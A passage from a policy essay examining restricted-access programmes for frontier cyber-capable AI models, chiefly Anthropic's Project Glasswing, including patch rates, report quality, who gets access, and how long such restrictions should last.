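*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, gave the first figures. The company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75, or 14%. It gave three explanations: most reports were still within the usual 90 days before disclosure, some repairs happened without a public notice, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down.

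According to the same update, maintainers took an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. That average probably covers only the flaws they had already repaired, which would leave out those that take longer. If it covered every reported flaw, and maintainers worked at a steady rate, they would have repaired 95% after six weeks.

Later records look much worse. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public records in early September, with another 2,096 reported to maintainers and awaiting fixes. By 2 November, the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15, to 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

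Maintainers are probably not quite that slow. Anthropic didn't update the records between May and September, so they don't reliably show when repairs happened. VulnCheck also sells security services and has persistently criticized the project. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and found only part of the criticism justified. The records cover open-source software, so they can miss repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

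The partners' figures are incomplete in another way. In October, Anthropic announced that its partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, in addition to 5,500 from its own scans. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches so far, or about 7% of the flaws. But fewer than half of the 33 reports behind the partners' figures gave a patch count, often because repairs were still under way. The true percentage is therefore higher, though nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

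Organisations that fix their own code can be much quicker. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, patched more than 2,100 in its first three weeks using a weaker model. Anthropic attributes the difference to these businesses not having to wait for volunteers. A delay that is long enough for Mozilla may therefore be too short for a small open-source project.

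Checking reports takes time even when there is nothing to fix. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The company sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for every finding. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 weren't security flaws. Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, but that rate may not apply to unchecked reports.

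VulnCheck counted 442 publicly listed flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found evidence that attackers had used only two. Most of the flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time, which is the purpose of a head start. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many similar flaws attackers would have used without the programme.

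### Knowledge that no one can patch

Anthropic runs a separate programme that gives approved life scientists access to advanced biology functions. Delay is less valuable there because no update can stop a method for growing a dangerous virus from working.

People can still use a delay to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment and make it harder to order the materials needed for a biological attack, but these preparations take longer than most software repairs. The new US rules on synthetic DNA, for example, take almost a year to come fully into effect. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind in biology too, they would match a frontier model released alongside the rules well before those rules took full effect.

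A restricted biology model needs stricter limits on who gets dangerous answers than a cyber model does, because its developers can't rely on a later patch to make up for admitting the wrong people. A cyber programme can tolerate a few such mistakes if software makers repair the flaws soon afterwards.

### Who may defend themselves

Supporters of restriction argue that since someone will use these capabilities first, it should be the people responsible for important software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research institute IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access program" and urges governments to treat such models as an urgent national security risk. In May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a Mythos-class model. If so, releasing the model to the public instead of a small group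 would have let attackers exploit it.

In April 2026, OpenAI objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves. Most organisations that attackers target will never be on a list of critical companies, and they know their own systems better than an AI developer does. A developer that picks who gets access also influences competition between security firms. Axios described the access programmes as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because firms with the strongest models have an advantage over firms without them. A researcher told IT Brew that it was still a "huge, open question" how much Glasswing's expansion would help people and organisations with fewer resources. Refusing a defender can also hinder the response to an attack, as Hugging Face found in July.

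OpenAI's own restrictions have since become hard to distinguish from what it criticised. It limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders, then did much the same with Astra's advanced functions and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI could reply that it objected to hand-picking defenders and that its programme lets them apply and prove who they are. That is a real difference from Glasswing as it began in April, when Anthropic chose the partners, but much less of one from the October programme, in which independent researchers can apply for Defense Access.

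For foreign defenders, the US government's role may be the bigger concern. The government helps review applications for Anthropic's least restricted tier, and a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first after the June suspension. A foreign electricity company could lose its best defensive tool because of a decision in Washington unrelated to its own conduct.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details needed to check its claims. If he is right about Mythos, attackers already had similar tools and Glasswing gained little time. Some outside evidence suggests that Mythos did have an advantage. Anthropic cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated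 cyberattacks from start to finish, and Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with Anthropic's previous model. Neither comparison shows how long the advantage lasted.

A sensible compromise is to restrict direct access while giving the results to many more people. An approved security firm could use Mythos to scan a hospital's network and repair the flaws it found, without the hospital's staff prompting the model. Anthropic's rules already allow this if the firm gets separate approval and its staff review everything the customer receives. The hospital still depends on the firm, and someone has to pay for the work, but the number of people with direct access stays small.

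### Using the time

Delay is most valuable when it leads to protections that keep working after the capability has spread. Finding and repairing individual flaws only partly achieves this, since the next model may find flaws the current one missed. Anthropic's May update advises software makers to release repairs faster and make them easier to install. It also recommends measures that don't depend on any single repair, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping full logs. In the longer term, developers can remove a whole class of flaws by rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

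By this argument, restriction should end once the most important systems have these protections, because keeping the model from ordinary defenders then does more harm than good. It also follows that a developer should state what it expects defenders to finish during the delay and publish their progress. The available patching figures are too incomplete to show whether another two months would allow most of the remaining repairs or just add to the maintainers' backlog.

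It would also help if someone other than the developer tested the model and judged how long a delay should last. The US government introduced a testing framework in August 2026, but it is voluntary, so a developer can still release a model before defenders are ready.
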